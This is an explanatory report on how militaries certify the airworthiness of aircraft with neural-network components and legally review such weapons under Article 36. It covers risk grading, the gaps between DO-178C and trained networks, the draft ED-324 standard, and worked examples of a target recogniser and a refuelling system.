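# How militaries certify and legally review machine learning in combat aircraft and weapons

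## What are the two reviews, and what does machine learning change?

Armed forces put new combat aircraft and weapons through two reviews. A military airworthiness authority decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. In a weapons legal review, a state assesses whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Different people carry out the two reviews, using different evidence, and an aircraft built to attack targets may need both. Both reviews developed when engineers specified what a system should do and then built it to match. Some aircraft and weapons now contain software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, and no specification lists everything it will do.

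### Airworthiness

Airworthiness is the ability of an aircraft in a given configuration to begin, sustain and complete flight safely within approved limits. This definition follows the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) instruction *DoD Airworthiness Policy*. The configuration is the particular build of the aircraft, including its equipment and software, so an authority approves a build rather than a model name. Because approval applies within limits, an aircraft may be airworthy only up to a certain speed or load.

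SKYbrary's *Airworthiness*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, gives two other definitions. For the International Civil Aviation Organization, an airworthy aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The UK Ministry of Defence requires that it operate without significant hazard to aircrew, ground crew, passengers or third parties. In *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a 2017 briefing from the US Air Force's airworthiness office, Mueller said that authorities use different terms but "the concept is the same". That is broadly right, though the British definition usefully mentions people outside the aircraft, who are the main concern when nobody is inside it. An uncrewed aircraft may pose no risk to a crew, but a separate DoD rule still requires officials to identify and accept the risks to people on the ground, to property and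 to the environment.

Each US military department has its own airworthiness authority, who is a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) assigns this role to the commander of Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and sustains the service's equipment. The commander appoints a Technical Airworthiness Authority to lead the engineers who make the assessment, and the office that manages the process must be sufficiently independent of both the acquisition programme and the operators. An aircraft generally needs approval before its first flight. Approval means that the level of safety is appropriate and that the responsible official has accepted the remaining risk. European states each regulate their own military aircraft, which fall outside the rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the EU's civil regulator, as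 de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space explain in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025).

The American definition of an "air system" includes any weapons the aircraft is meant to use. An airworthiness authority therefore examines bombs and missiles, but as possible dangers to the flight. Airworthiness does not cover whether a force may lawfully use them against a given target.

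### The legal review of weapons

The duty to answer that kind of question comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. This determination is called an "Article 36 review".

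The phrase "some or all" gives the reviewer more than two possible answers. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), illustrates this with poison, which is unlawful in itself, and with a precise weapon used against civilians, where only the manner of use is unlawful. The review should keep a weapon like poison out of the arsenal, and should lead to restrictions on a weapon when only some of its uses would be unlawful. The reviewer considers the normal or expected use and need not predict every possible abuse. Two armed forces could therefore properly reach different conclusions about the same missile, because they plan to use it differently or have signed different treaties.

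The idea has a forerunner in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, whose parties gave up explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grammes because such arms "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". In the closing clause they also reserved the right to reach a further understanding on "future improvements which science may effect in the armament of troops". The ICRC regards the Declaration as the first international instrument to refer to the legal assessment of new military technology. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, goes further and finds an obligation to review in it. The text hardly supports that, because it left the parties free to negotiate once somebody had drafted a precise proposal, whereas Article 36 already requires each state to conduct its own reviews.

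Jevglevskaja argues in *International Law and Weapons Review* that each state has to conduct its own legal reviews because most weapons in state arsenals, unlike chemical and biological weapons, have no specific treaty. Such weapons fall under general rules, such as the bans on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and these rules are abstract until somebody applies them to a particular device.

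Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a standing committee or a single official may carry out the review. Buchan notes that states tend to keep the results secret. The ICRC recommends a review at the earliest possible stage and in any case before use. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it set up a formal review mechanism in 1974, three years before the Protocol, and conducts reviews as a matter of policy.

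### How a learned component works

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that engineers wrote. An uncrewed combat aircraft, for example, might have two. One flies manoeuvres, using data such as speed, height and the positions of other aircraft to issue commands to the flight controls. The other recognises targets in infrared images. It draws a box around each object it classifies as, say, a tank or a missile launcher, and attaches a confidence score. A human operator receives this output and decides what to do.

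The aircraft is imaginary, but the industry is interested in its two functions. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) lists evasive manoeuvres and target identification among the things that military avionics with machine learning must account for. The recogniser is based on a hypothetical one that de Cacqueray and colleagues worked through for a surveillance drone.

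Both components are neural networks, that is, long chains of simple arithmetic. What a network computes depends on a large set of numbers called weights. To train the recogniser, engineers collect infrared images and label what each one contains. The network processes an image, and a formula called the loss function turns the error in its answer into a single number. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Over n labelled images, training looks for weights w that make the average loss small:

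L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, f(xᵢ; w) the network's answer and ℓ the loss for that one answer.

Nobody can label the correct stick movement for every instant of air combat, so engineers would more likely train the manoeuvring component by reinforcement learning. The network flies a simulated aircraft many times, a scoring rule rewards good outcomes, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. The trained network's behaviour depends on the scoring rule and on how closely the simulator matches real flight.

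Engineers test the trained model on data that they kept out of training. De Cacqueray and colleagues require that each image belong to only one dataset, since a test on training images would partly measure what the model had memorised. They count a detection only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds 0.5. Two 100-pixel boxes that share 70 pixels score 70/130, or 0.54, and pass, while two that share 60 pixels score 60/140, or 0.43, and fail. Mean average precision summarises the results across all classes of target, including missed targets and false alarms. Because it is an average, a good score can hide a poor result in one kind of terrain.

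### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

A reviewer of ordinary aviation software can find the reason for a behaviour by reading the code. DO-178, a widely used standard for airborne software, rests on the principle that every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) says that developers of a neural network cannot simply pass requirements down to explicit lines of code. The code that runs a network only multiplies and adds, and nearly the same code could recognise tanks or cats. What the network recognises depends on its weights, and no single weight corresponds to "detect tanks in snow". *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that some models build inner representations of the data that are powerful but not interpretable.

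Testing only partly makes up for this. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 forms. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test.

Buchan argues that even if tests show a weapon distinguishes combatants from civilians very reliably, without a technical explanation this may be "more luck than judgement". That is somewhat too severe, because a long record of success on representative data is evidence of how the weapon will perform in similar conditions, though much weaker evidence of how it will perform in others.

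A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The published requirements for the hypothetical recogniser contain an example. They list desert among the regions where the system must operate, but the datasets are divided equally among snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas, and include no desert. De Cacqueray and colleagues offer these lists only as illustrations, but a recogniser built to them could pass every test and then encounter desert for the first time on a mission. At some hours, desert ground and a parked vehicle have nearly the same temperature, so an infrared image shows little contrast between them.

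An enemy may also cause the shift deliberately, by setting out decoys or jamming the infrared sensor. The recogniser's requirements provide for decoys in 10 per cent of the images in most datasets and 40 per cent of those in a special robustness test, but the designers have to guess what the decoys will look like. Guessing is harder because a military customer may be unwilling to tell the manufacturer exactly where and how it intends to fly.

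### Frozen models, retraining and online learning

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) distinguishes between networks that operate with weights frozen after training and those that use online learning, which adjusts the weights during operation. A frozen model applies the same calculation on every flight, but it can still surprise its users when it receives new inputs.

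Retraining lies between the two. Engineers change the model's weights on the ground with new data, test the result and issue it as an update, so the aircraft flies with a series of frozen models. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect military users to want such updates more often than civil users do, to keep up with new threats and countermeasures.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, similarly distinguishes "learned" (static) AI from "learning" (dynamic) AI in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, and it wants separate safety assurance methods for each. Engineers can complete the assurance of a learned system during design and validation, according to a passage quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. A learning system may adapt "in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*,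 and so become less safe than it was at the start.

Legal writers do not always distinguish between online learning, frozen models and retraining. Buchan warns that a system capable of machine learning can acquire and update knowledge throughout its life and may therefore behave in ways that its tests did not reveal. This is true of online learning, but a frozen model does not change in that way, and a retrained model changes in steps that a reviewer could in principle inspect.

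### What each reviewer must ask about each component

Suppose the example aircraft comes up for approval with both models frozen. The airworthiness authority has to decide whether the aircraft can begin, sustain and complete flight safely within its limits while the manoeuvring component is in control, and what danger a bad command from that component would pose to people below. For the recogniser, the authority must first ask whether a wrong or missing label could affect flight safety. The answer may depend on what else on board uses the recogniser's output.

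The legal reviewer has to decide whether relying on the recogniser, when the force uses the aircraft where and how it expects to, would lead to attacks that international law prohibits, for instance because the recogniser labels a civilian lorry as a military truck. The questions about the manoeuvring component are less obvious. The reviewer has to decide whether a component that only flies the aircraft is part of a weapon or a means of warfare at all and, if it is, whether the way it flies could make an otherwise lawful attack unlawful.

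## How does a military authority decide that an aircraft may fly?

In the US Air Force, the decision follows a series of documents. Engineers in the programme office, which buys and manages the aircraft, write most of them. Experts working for the Technical Airworthiness Authority check them independently.

In December 2024 DoD replaced its 2013 airworthiness directive, DoDD 5030.61, with an instruction of the same number. The Air Force issued a new edition of its own detailed instruction, DAFI 62-601, on 30 June 2025. According to AFACPO, a website that summarises acquisition guidance, the new edition still requires an independent assessment of the design and approval through the Technical Airworthiness Authority. The Department of the Air Force had set out the individual steps in the 2022 edition. It streamlined some of them in an April 2024 memorandum and planned to make those changes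 permanent in the new edition.

### From plan to certificate

The programme's chief engineer first writes an airworthiness plan, which describes the aircraft and its intended use, the data the assessment will need, and the approvals the programme will seek. The Technical Airworthiness Authority must approve the plan before the government awards the contract, because the contract has to oblige the manufacturer to supply the data. If the aircraft has a learned component, a programme office that does not ask for the training data and training records at this stage may have no right to see them later.

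The next step is to set the certification basis, the agreed list of criteria and standards against which the authority will judge this aircraft type. The chief engineer draws it from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. The handbook's C edition, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), covers subjects including structures, propulsion, software, armaments and passenger safety. Each criterion has a standard and a method of compliance, which is a way of showing that the aircraft meets the standard. The handbook applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but it is only guidance, and nobody can cite it as a requirement. The chief engineer selects and adapts its criteria for each programme, a step called tailoring, and can, for example, omit those for ejection seats if the aircraft has no cockpit. The tailored criteria become binding on the programme when the authority approves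 them.

The US Air Force published MIL-HDBK-516D, the D edition of its handbook on airworthiness certification criteria, on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a notice by lesliehenry1 from an aerospace consultancy. The new edition separates the checks that a programme must finish before flight testing from those it can leave until the aircraft enters operations, and sorts them into examination, analysis, demonstration and test.

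The engineers then design the aircraft and collect evidence. The chief engineer writes a compliance report that matches the evidence to each criterion and lists any the aircraft fails to meet. The authority's experts make their own findings. According to the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021), an Airworthiness Board of senior engineers, with a member from the Air Force Safety Center, advises the authority.

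An aircraft that fails to meet a criterion may still be allowed to fly. The Air Force treats the unmet criterion as a sign of a possible hazard to flight. The programme manager must either eliminate the hazard or take it to an official for risk acceptance, a signed decision to operate despite a stated remaining risk. Under DoD's acquisition rules, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. The Technical Airworthiness Authority must see every serious or high assessment before either official decides. People with a schedule to meet therefore do not have sole control over how a risk is graded, though their superiors decide whether to accept it.

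Large programmes used to seek risk acceptance several times during testing. Under the 2024 memorandum, the acquisition chain accepts the design's high risks once, before first flight, and the test centre manages the risks of the tests. The programme office must report any new high risk immediately, and the acquisition executive reviews the high risks at least once a year. But engineers may retrain a learned component several times during a test campaign, so the model flying a year later may differ from the one whose risks the acquisition chain accepted.

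Once the risks have been accepted, the Technical Airworthiness Authority can issue one of two approvals. A Military Type Certificate is for a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. Serious or high risks count as evidence that it does not, although the authority may issue the certificate anyway. A Military Flight Release is for a design with more risk than the Air Force expects of a mature aircraft. It lasts for a limited time and usually covers a temporary activity such as flight testing. The programme manager then issues a separate certificate for each aircraft that matches the approved configuration and is in a safe condition.

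### Grading a hazard

The grades of risk come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. It is still in use, as the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in a safety supplement dated 1 May. It may be revised, because a working group had identified 62 gaps in it, according to slides from a 2024 conference of NDIA, the US defence industry association.

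An engineer grades each hazard by the severity of the accident it could cause and by the probability of that accident. In the 2012 text, a catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable somebody, do irreversible and significant harm to the environment, or cost at least 10 million dollars. Critical accidents include partial disability and losses of 1 to 10 million dollars, and the scale continues down through marginal to negligible. Probability runs from frequent to improbable over the life of an item. The two grades together give the risk:

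| Probability (example thresholds) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

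The Air Force has its own version of this matrix for airworthiness, so the boundaries may differ in a real programme, but the method is the same.

One hazard of the example aircraft is that the manoeuvring component could command a dive from which the aircraft cannot recover. If this happens once in a million flight hours and each aircraft flies for 5,000 hours in its life, the chance of losing a given aircraft this way is 5,000/1,000,000, or 0.005, which is classed as occasional. If the aircraft costs more than 10 million dollars, its loss is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt, so the risk is high with or without a crew. The loss of a 5-million-dollar aircraft is only critical if nobody is hurt, which lowers the risk to serious.

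The danger to people on the ground needs a separate calculation. A simple estimate multiplies the crash rate r by the flight hours T, the area A that the wreckage strikes and the number of people D per unit of area:

P(death on the ground) ≈ r × T × A × D

With a crash area of 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres, the results for farmland with 50 people per square kilometre and a test range with 0.1 are:

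| Accident | Chance over one aircraft's life | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the aircraft, anywhere | 0.005 | Occasional | High |
| Death on the ground, farmland | 0.00025 | Remote | Serious |
| Death on the ground, test range | 0.0000005 | Improbable | Medium |

An operating limit that keeps the aircraft over the range therefore protects people even if the network is not improved, but it does not protect the aircraft.

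The accuracy of these figures depends on the crash rate, which is the hardest number to obtain. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure occurs no more than once in a million hours, testers need about three million hours without a failure. Twenty aircraft flying 300 hours a year each would take 500 years to fly that long. A simulator can supply the hours much faster, but it cannot show how the component behaves in conditions that the simulator reproduces inaccurately.

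### Uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft goes through the same steps, and the people at risk include those in other aircraft. For a collision, exposure is the number of aircraft nearby. Flying in closed airspace reduces that number, but an uncrewed aircraft designed to accompany crewed fighters will fly close to people on every mission.

The Air Force relaxes the process for some small uncrewed aircraft. At its test centre, engineers may skip the design assessment when they cannot reasonably carry one out and there is a compelling military need to fly. They must instead examine the manuals, the intended use, the safety procedures and the flight history of the type and the individual aircraft. An official must still accept the risk, and the approval is called a Military Flight Release. Flight history is weaker evidence for a learned component than for a wing or an engine, because new software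 can change how an aircraft behaves without changing how it looks.

### Grading software by how much it controls

Engineers can rarely estimate the probability of a software failure from past data, so MIL-STD-882E grades software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. Software is autonomous when it controls hazardous equipment and nothing else can detect an error and intervene in time. It is semi-autonomous when an independent mechanism or a person has time to step in. The third category covers software whose commands cannot cause harm without a further action, or are backed by redundant protection. The fourth covers software that only informs a person's decisions, and the fifth covers software with no effect on safety.

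The severity of a potential accident and the software's degree of control determine a criticality index from 1 to 5. If the accident would be catastrophic, autonomous and semi-autonomous software receive a 1, and purely informative software receives a 3. Software with an index of 1 needs thorough safety testing and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code. If the programme does not complete this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

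The manoeuvring component clearly belongs at index 1. If the recogniser's labels appear only on an operator's screen and do not influence the flight path, the recogniser does not affect flight safety. But if the manoeuvring component steers by the recogniser's boxes, a false detection could send the aircraft towards the ground or another aircraft, so the recogniser belongs at index 1 too.

Civil aviation uses a related scale, which many military programmes have adopted. Its development assurance levels set how rigorously engineers must develop an item, based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the airborne software standard, sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. The scale measures the care taken in development, and engineers cannot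 convert level A directly into a failure rate.

### Why European states certify their own

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, excludes "state aircraft", which include those used in military, customs and police services. The EU's 2018 aviation regulation likewise does not apply to aircraft while they carry out military activities under a member state's control. This exclusion follows from the EU treaties' rule that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can still certify the civil features of a military aircraft, as it did for the Airbus A400M transport, whose military functions needed separate approval.

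Each state therefore needs its own military rules. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, publishes guidance on German requirements for certifying aviation products and approving the organisations that design and build them. Authorities can take technical criteria from the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (EMACC, 2018), which a forum of national military airworthiness authorities endorsed. Like MIL-HDBK-516, EMACC is a catalogue from which an authority and a manufacturer assemble a certification basis, and it does not itself confer approval. A shared catalogue also makes it easier for one state to recognise another's certificate.

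The resemblance is deliberate, because the 2018 revision aligned all of EMACC's criteria with the C edition of the American handbook. A European authority that takes its software criteria from that revision will probably have the same difficulty with neural networks as the US Air Force does.

### Where DO-178C stops fitting a neural network

The US Air Force advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns programme offices that neural networks and similar software typically do not meet all of MIL-HDBK-516's expectations for verifying software. A programme that uses them in a safety-critical function may need a special architecture and a tailored set of standards. The *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a collection of official documents kept by the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, still listed the advisory as current in early 2026.

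The advisory attributes the problem partly to non-deterministic behaviour, which is misleading for a frozen model. The problem is how the model responds to new inputs. DO-178C assumes at several points that someone can work out this response from the design.

The first difficulty concerns low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. A high-level requirement might be that the aircraft must not descend below 150 metres while manoeuvring. In ordinary software, one supporting low-level requirement could be that the software commands the nose up by five degrees if height is under 200 metres and the rate of descent exceeds 10 metres a second. Reviewers can check that the low-level requirements together achieve the high-level one, and then that the code matches them.

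Nobody writes such requirements for a trained network. A developer could declare the network's weights to be the low-level requirements. Every multiplication in the code would then trace to a known weight, but nothing would link the weights to the rule about 150 metres. A developer could instead treat the training examples as requirements, but these would be incomplete, because a set of 50,000 labelled images gives the right answer only for those images.

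Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise, fails in a different way. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition independently affects its decision. For the rule above, that takes three tests: one with the aircraft low and descending fast, one low but descending slowly, and one high but descending fast. Code that the tests never reach may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function.

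The code of a simple network has hardly any decisions. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A single image passing through thousands of units will almost certainly produce both negative and positive sums, so one test can achieve full coverage at level A while providing almost no evidence of whether the network recognises tanks. Engineers could instead demand coverage of the combinations of active and inactive units, but for 1,000 units they might have to test up to 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations, a number with 302 digits.

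Boundary testing has a similar problem. For the ordinary rule, a tester would try heights just above and below 200 metres, because the behaviour changes there. The recogniser also changes its answer somewhere between an image of a tank and an image of a lorry, but no document specifies where.

Much of DO-178C still works for machine learning. Engineers can use it to verify that the software runs within its time and memory limits, that they control its versions, and that the aircraft carries out exactly the calculation that the trained model specifies, but not that the calculation is the right one. The gap analysis *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), from the European standards body EUROCAE, lists problems that a future standard would have to solve. Proposals for learning assurance are attempts to solve them through planned and documented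 checks on the data, the training and the trained model.

### Accepting a risk that a civil regulator would refuse

A civil manufacturer that cannot meet the software objectives has few options. The FAA issues a type certificate only when it finds that the design meets the regulations and minimum standards. It can accept another method that provides equivalent safety, or let an unproven aircraft fly with restrictions under an experimental certificate. It cannot approve an airliner for passenger service on the grounds that the airline needs it enough to accept a high risk.

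A military authority can let an aircraft fly even if its manoeuvring component fails some of the software criteria. The chief engineer records the failures and grades the resulting hazards. The acquisition executive may then accept a high risk, and the Technical Airworthiness Authority may issue a flight release that confines the aircraft to a test range for a few months. This is reasonable for a prototype, because the flights can provide evidence that nobody could obtain on the ground. Using the same risk acceptance to put the aircraft into service is harder to defend, because accepting a risk doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the network.

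Britain also allows for judgement. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) acknowledges that aviation lacks suitable standards for AI and keeps the existing principles in force for now. Developers who cannot show compliance must argue in a safety case, supported by rigorous trials, that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Components that affect propulsion or flight control must also have fail-safe modes.

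Under US Department of the Air Force policy, commanders "retain the prerogative to conduct missions" in emergencies when a timely assessment or approval is not feasible, while taking prudent measures to reduce the risk. An aircraft with a learned component could therefore fly in combat before airworthiness engineers had finished assessing it.

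## What evidence can an airworthiness authority demand for a neural network?

When DO-178C does not suit a neural network, the authority must put something else in the certification basis. It can demand records of how the developer chose the data and trained the model, results from tests on data kept out of training, and, for some networks, a mathematical proof about the model's behaviour. Civil aviation bodies have worked out most of these demands, and Capdevila Llompart found in 2023 that military efforts lagged behind theirs. Since military aviation commonly adapts civil standards, a European military authority will probably start from the civil work.

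In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) recommends that an authority ask five questions before discussing a route to approval: what the component is for, what its limits are, what data it learned from, what evidence supports it, and how the operator will monitor its performance in service. The paper also recommends that the authority decide early which documents, test results and audits it needs.

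### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code. The right arm runs up through tests of progressively larger parts, each checking the requirements at the same level on the left. A neural network does not fit this process because its detailed behaviour comes from training rather than a design. In 2020 EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W, made of two Vs, which EASA considers an essential finding of their joint project. The first V ends with a trained and tested model on the developer's computers. In the second, developers turn that model into software or hardware for the aircraft and test it again.

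A joint committee founded in 2019 has since drafted a standard based on the W-shaped process. Its members are EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and the G-34 committee of SAE International, another standards body. EUROCAE calls the draft ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The draft first groups one or more models, and the data processing they need to run, into a single unit called a machine learning constituent. At the system level, engineers use the ordinary methods of system design and safety assessment to set the constituent's functions, performance targets and development assurance level. They then refine these requirements until they are precise enough to guide data collection.

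Much of the refinement concerns the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers have designed a component to work and shown that it does. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the domain of the machine learning constituent from that of the whole system. The constituent's domain includes conditions that engineers would not normally list for an aircraft, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. It can also be narrower than the system's domain. If a recogniser performs badly in heavy rain, the developer may limit it to better weather than the aircraft can fly in, but must then deal with rain some other way. EASA therefore expects the requirements to include monitoring the domain and detecting inputs from outside it.

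In the next step, data management, the developer writes data quality requirements, which cover the origin of the data, the accuracy of the labels, protection against corruption and how well the whole collection represents the intended use. An outside company may label the data, but the developer must set the quality standard for the labels. If there are too few real images, engineers can rotate or crop the ones they have, or add synthetic ones.

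Engineers then divide the data into at least three separate sets. The training program uses the training set to adjust the weights, and the engineers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model. They must not use the test set until they have chosen, because the best score among several versions tends to overstate that version's accuracy. Suppose twenty versions are all really 90 per cent accurate and make unrelated errors. On a test set of 1,000 images, the best of them would score nearly 92 per cent on average by chance alone.

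During model design, the engineers select an architecture and a loss function, train the network, and document its layers, parameters and calculations. Validation, which has little to do with the validation set, then checks whether the requirements are correct and complete. EASA expects specialists in both the aircraft system and machine learning to review the limits of the operational design domain, including how one condition depends on another. Verification checks whether the data and the trained model meet the requirements. It includes the data because a good score on a poor test set is weak evidence that the model meets them.

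The second V is necessary because the model on the aircraft usually differs from the model in the laboratory. To fit a network onto a small processor, developers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The rounding changes the weights slightly, which can change how the network classifies an image near the border between two classes. Developers therefore have to test the network again on the hardware that will fly.

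The process gives an authority something to inspect at every step, but it does not set the thresholds a system must meet. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". For a combat aircraft, the military authority and its customer have to choose those thresholds.

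### A standard still in draft

EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with publication due on 31 December. The date had already slipped from June 2026, the target the committee gave the FAA in August 2025. By that August, SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE had just opened the draft to the public. The working title has also become more modest, changing from a "process standard" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to "considerations" on the working group's current page.

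The first issue will cover only non-adaptive, supervised models, which engineers train offline on labelled examples and freeze before use. It will also apply only up to level C, so developers cannot use it for a component that the safety assessment shows needs level A or B. The committee presents both limits as caution about a new technology, and intends to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue. Before that, it plans a report on where the first issue falls short for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

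In the example aircraft, the standard covers the recogniser only as long as its output does not steer the aircraft. The manoeuvring component most needs assurance, but the standard excludes it both because it is too critical and because it is trained by reinforcement learning.

The exclusion of reinforcement learning also has a technical reason. Most of the steps above act on labelled data, which reinforcement learning replaces with a scoring rule and a simulator. An authority could reasonably demand a comparison of the simulator with flight measurements, a review of the scoring rule for loopholes and a list of the situations covered in training, but it would have to write those demands largely by itself.

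EASA's own rules are at a similar stage. On 10 November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in data without labels), with reinforcement learning to follow, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' reprint of the agency's announcement. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular fields of aviation.

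The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. A manoeuvring component in air combat belongs in Level 3, "advanced automation", which covers systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention. In June, EASA (2026) addressed both Level 3 and reinforcement learning in a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. That draft is the closest civil guidance for the manoeuvring component, but it is exploratory and still a proposal.

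None of this binds a military aircraft unless a national authority copies it into a certification basis. De Cacqueray and colleagues doubt that EASA's specifications will be enough, and think armed forces may need further standards for robustness in combat.

### From a cloudy sky to a quarter of the images

The same paper illustrates the process by working through the first V for a hypothetical upgrade to a refuelling aircraft. In boom refuelling, a tanker flies in close formation with a receiver aircraft and passes fuel to it through a rigid pipe called a boom. Airbus already has a certified system that automates the boom. The upgrade would use a neural network to find the receiver in camera images, especially against complex backgrounds.

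The first step shrinks each image from the tanker's cameras to a standard size. Like the target recogniser, the network then returns a box, a class (here F-15 or F-16) and a confidence score for each aircraft. A last step scales the box back to the original image. The safety requirement is that an error have no worse than minor effects, which gives development assurance level D. That is a low level for a component that locates another aircraft in close formation. It makes sense only if something else, such as a second sensor or the operator, catches a wrong position in time, and an authority should ask to see the argument that this will happen before accepting the level.

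The accuracy requirement is stricter than the one for the target recogniser, where an overlap of just over 0.5 was enough. It uses a score averaged over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. At the strictest threshold, two 100-pixel boxes must share at least 98 pixels to pass (98/102, or 0.96), because sharing 97 gives an overlap of only 0.94 (97/103). The published requirements give the minimum average score only as a symbol, without a value, so the case has no pass mark.

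One requirement is that the component must work under clear and cloudy skies. De Cacqueray and colleagues carry it down to the images in this way:

| Stage | What the requirement becomes |
|---|---|
| System | Operate in clear and cloudy sky |
| Machine learning constituent | Operate on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons |
| Datasets | Each of the four conditions makes up 25 per cent of the training and validation sets and of two test sets |
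| Individual images | Each image carries a record of its lighting condition, which depends on its average brightness |

In a test set of 8,000 images, then, 2,000 must show a sunny morning. An inspector can count them, which is much better than relying on a developer's claim that the data are representative.

The chain also has weaknesses of the kind a reviewer should look for. A clear sky can be a night sky, but all four lighting conditions are in daytime, so night refuelling is lost between the first row and the second. Counting images would not reveal the omission. Average brightness is also a poor way to sort the images, because it cannot separate morning from afternoon. An overcast desert may also be brighter than a sunlit sea, and the tanker has to operate over both. The time on the flight recorder would be a better guide.

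Each quota also applies separately. Under another data requirement, 30 per cent of the images must show only F-15s, 30 per cent only F-16s and 30 per cent both, while 10 per cent must show no receiver. In the set of 8,000, an even mixture would include 600 sunny-morning images with only F-16s. But a developer could use only F-15s in all 2,000 sunny-morning images, meet both quotas exactly and never test the network on an F-16 in morning sun. To ensure that such combinations are tested, an authority has to set quotas for them, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each new condition.

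Equal quotas can also distort the result. Suppose the network finds the receiver in 80 per cent of cloudy-morning images and in every image from the other conditions, for an average of 95 per cent on the test set. If a force does 70 per cent of its refuelling on cloudy mornings, the network's success rate in service is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100, or 86 per cent. The authority should therefore ask for the result in each condition as well as the average.

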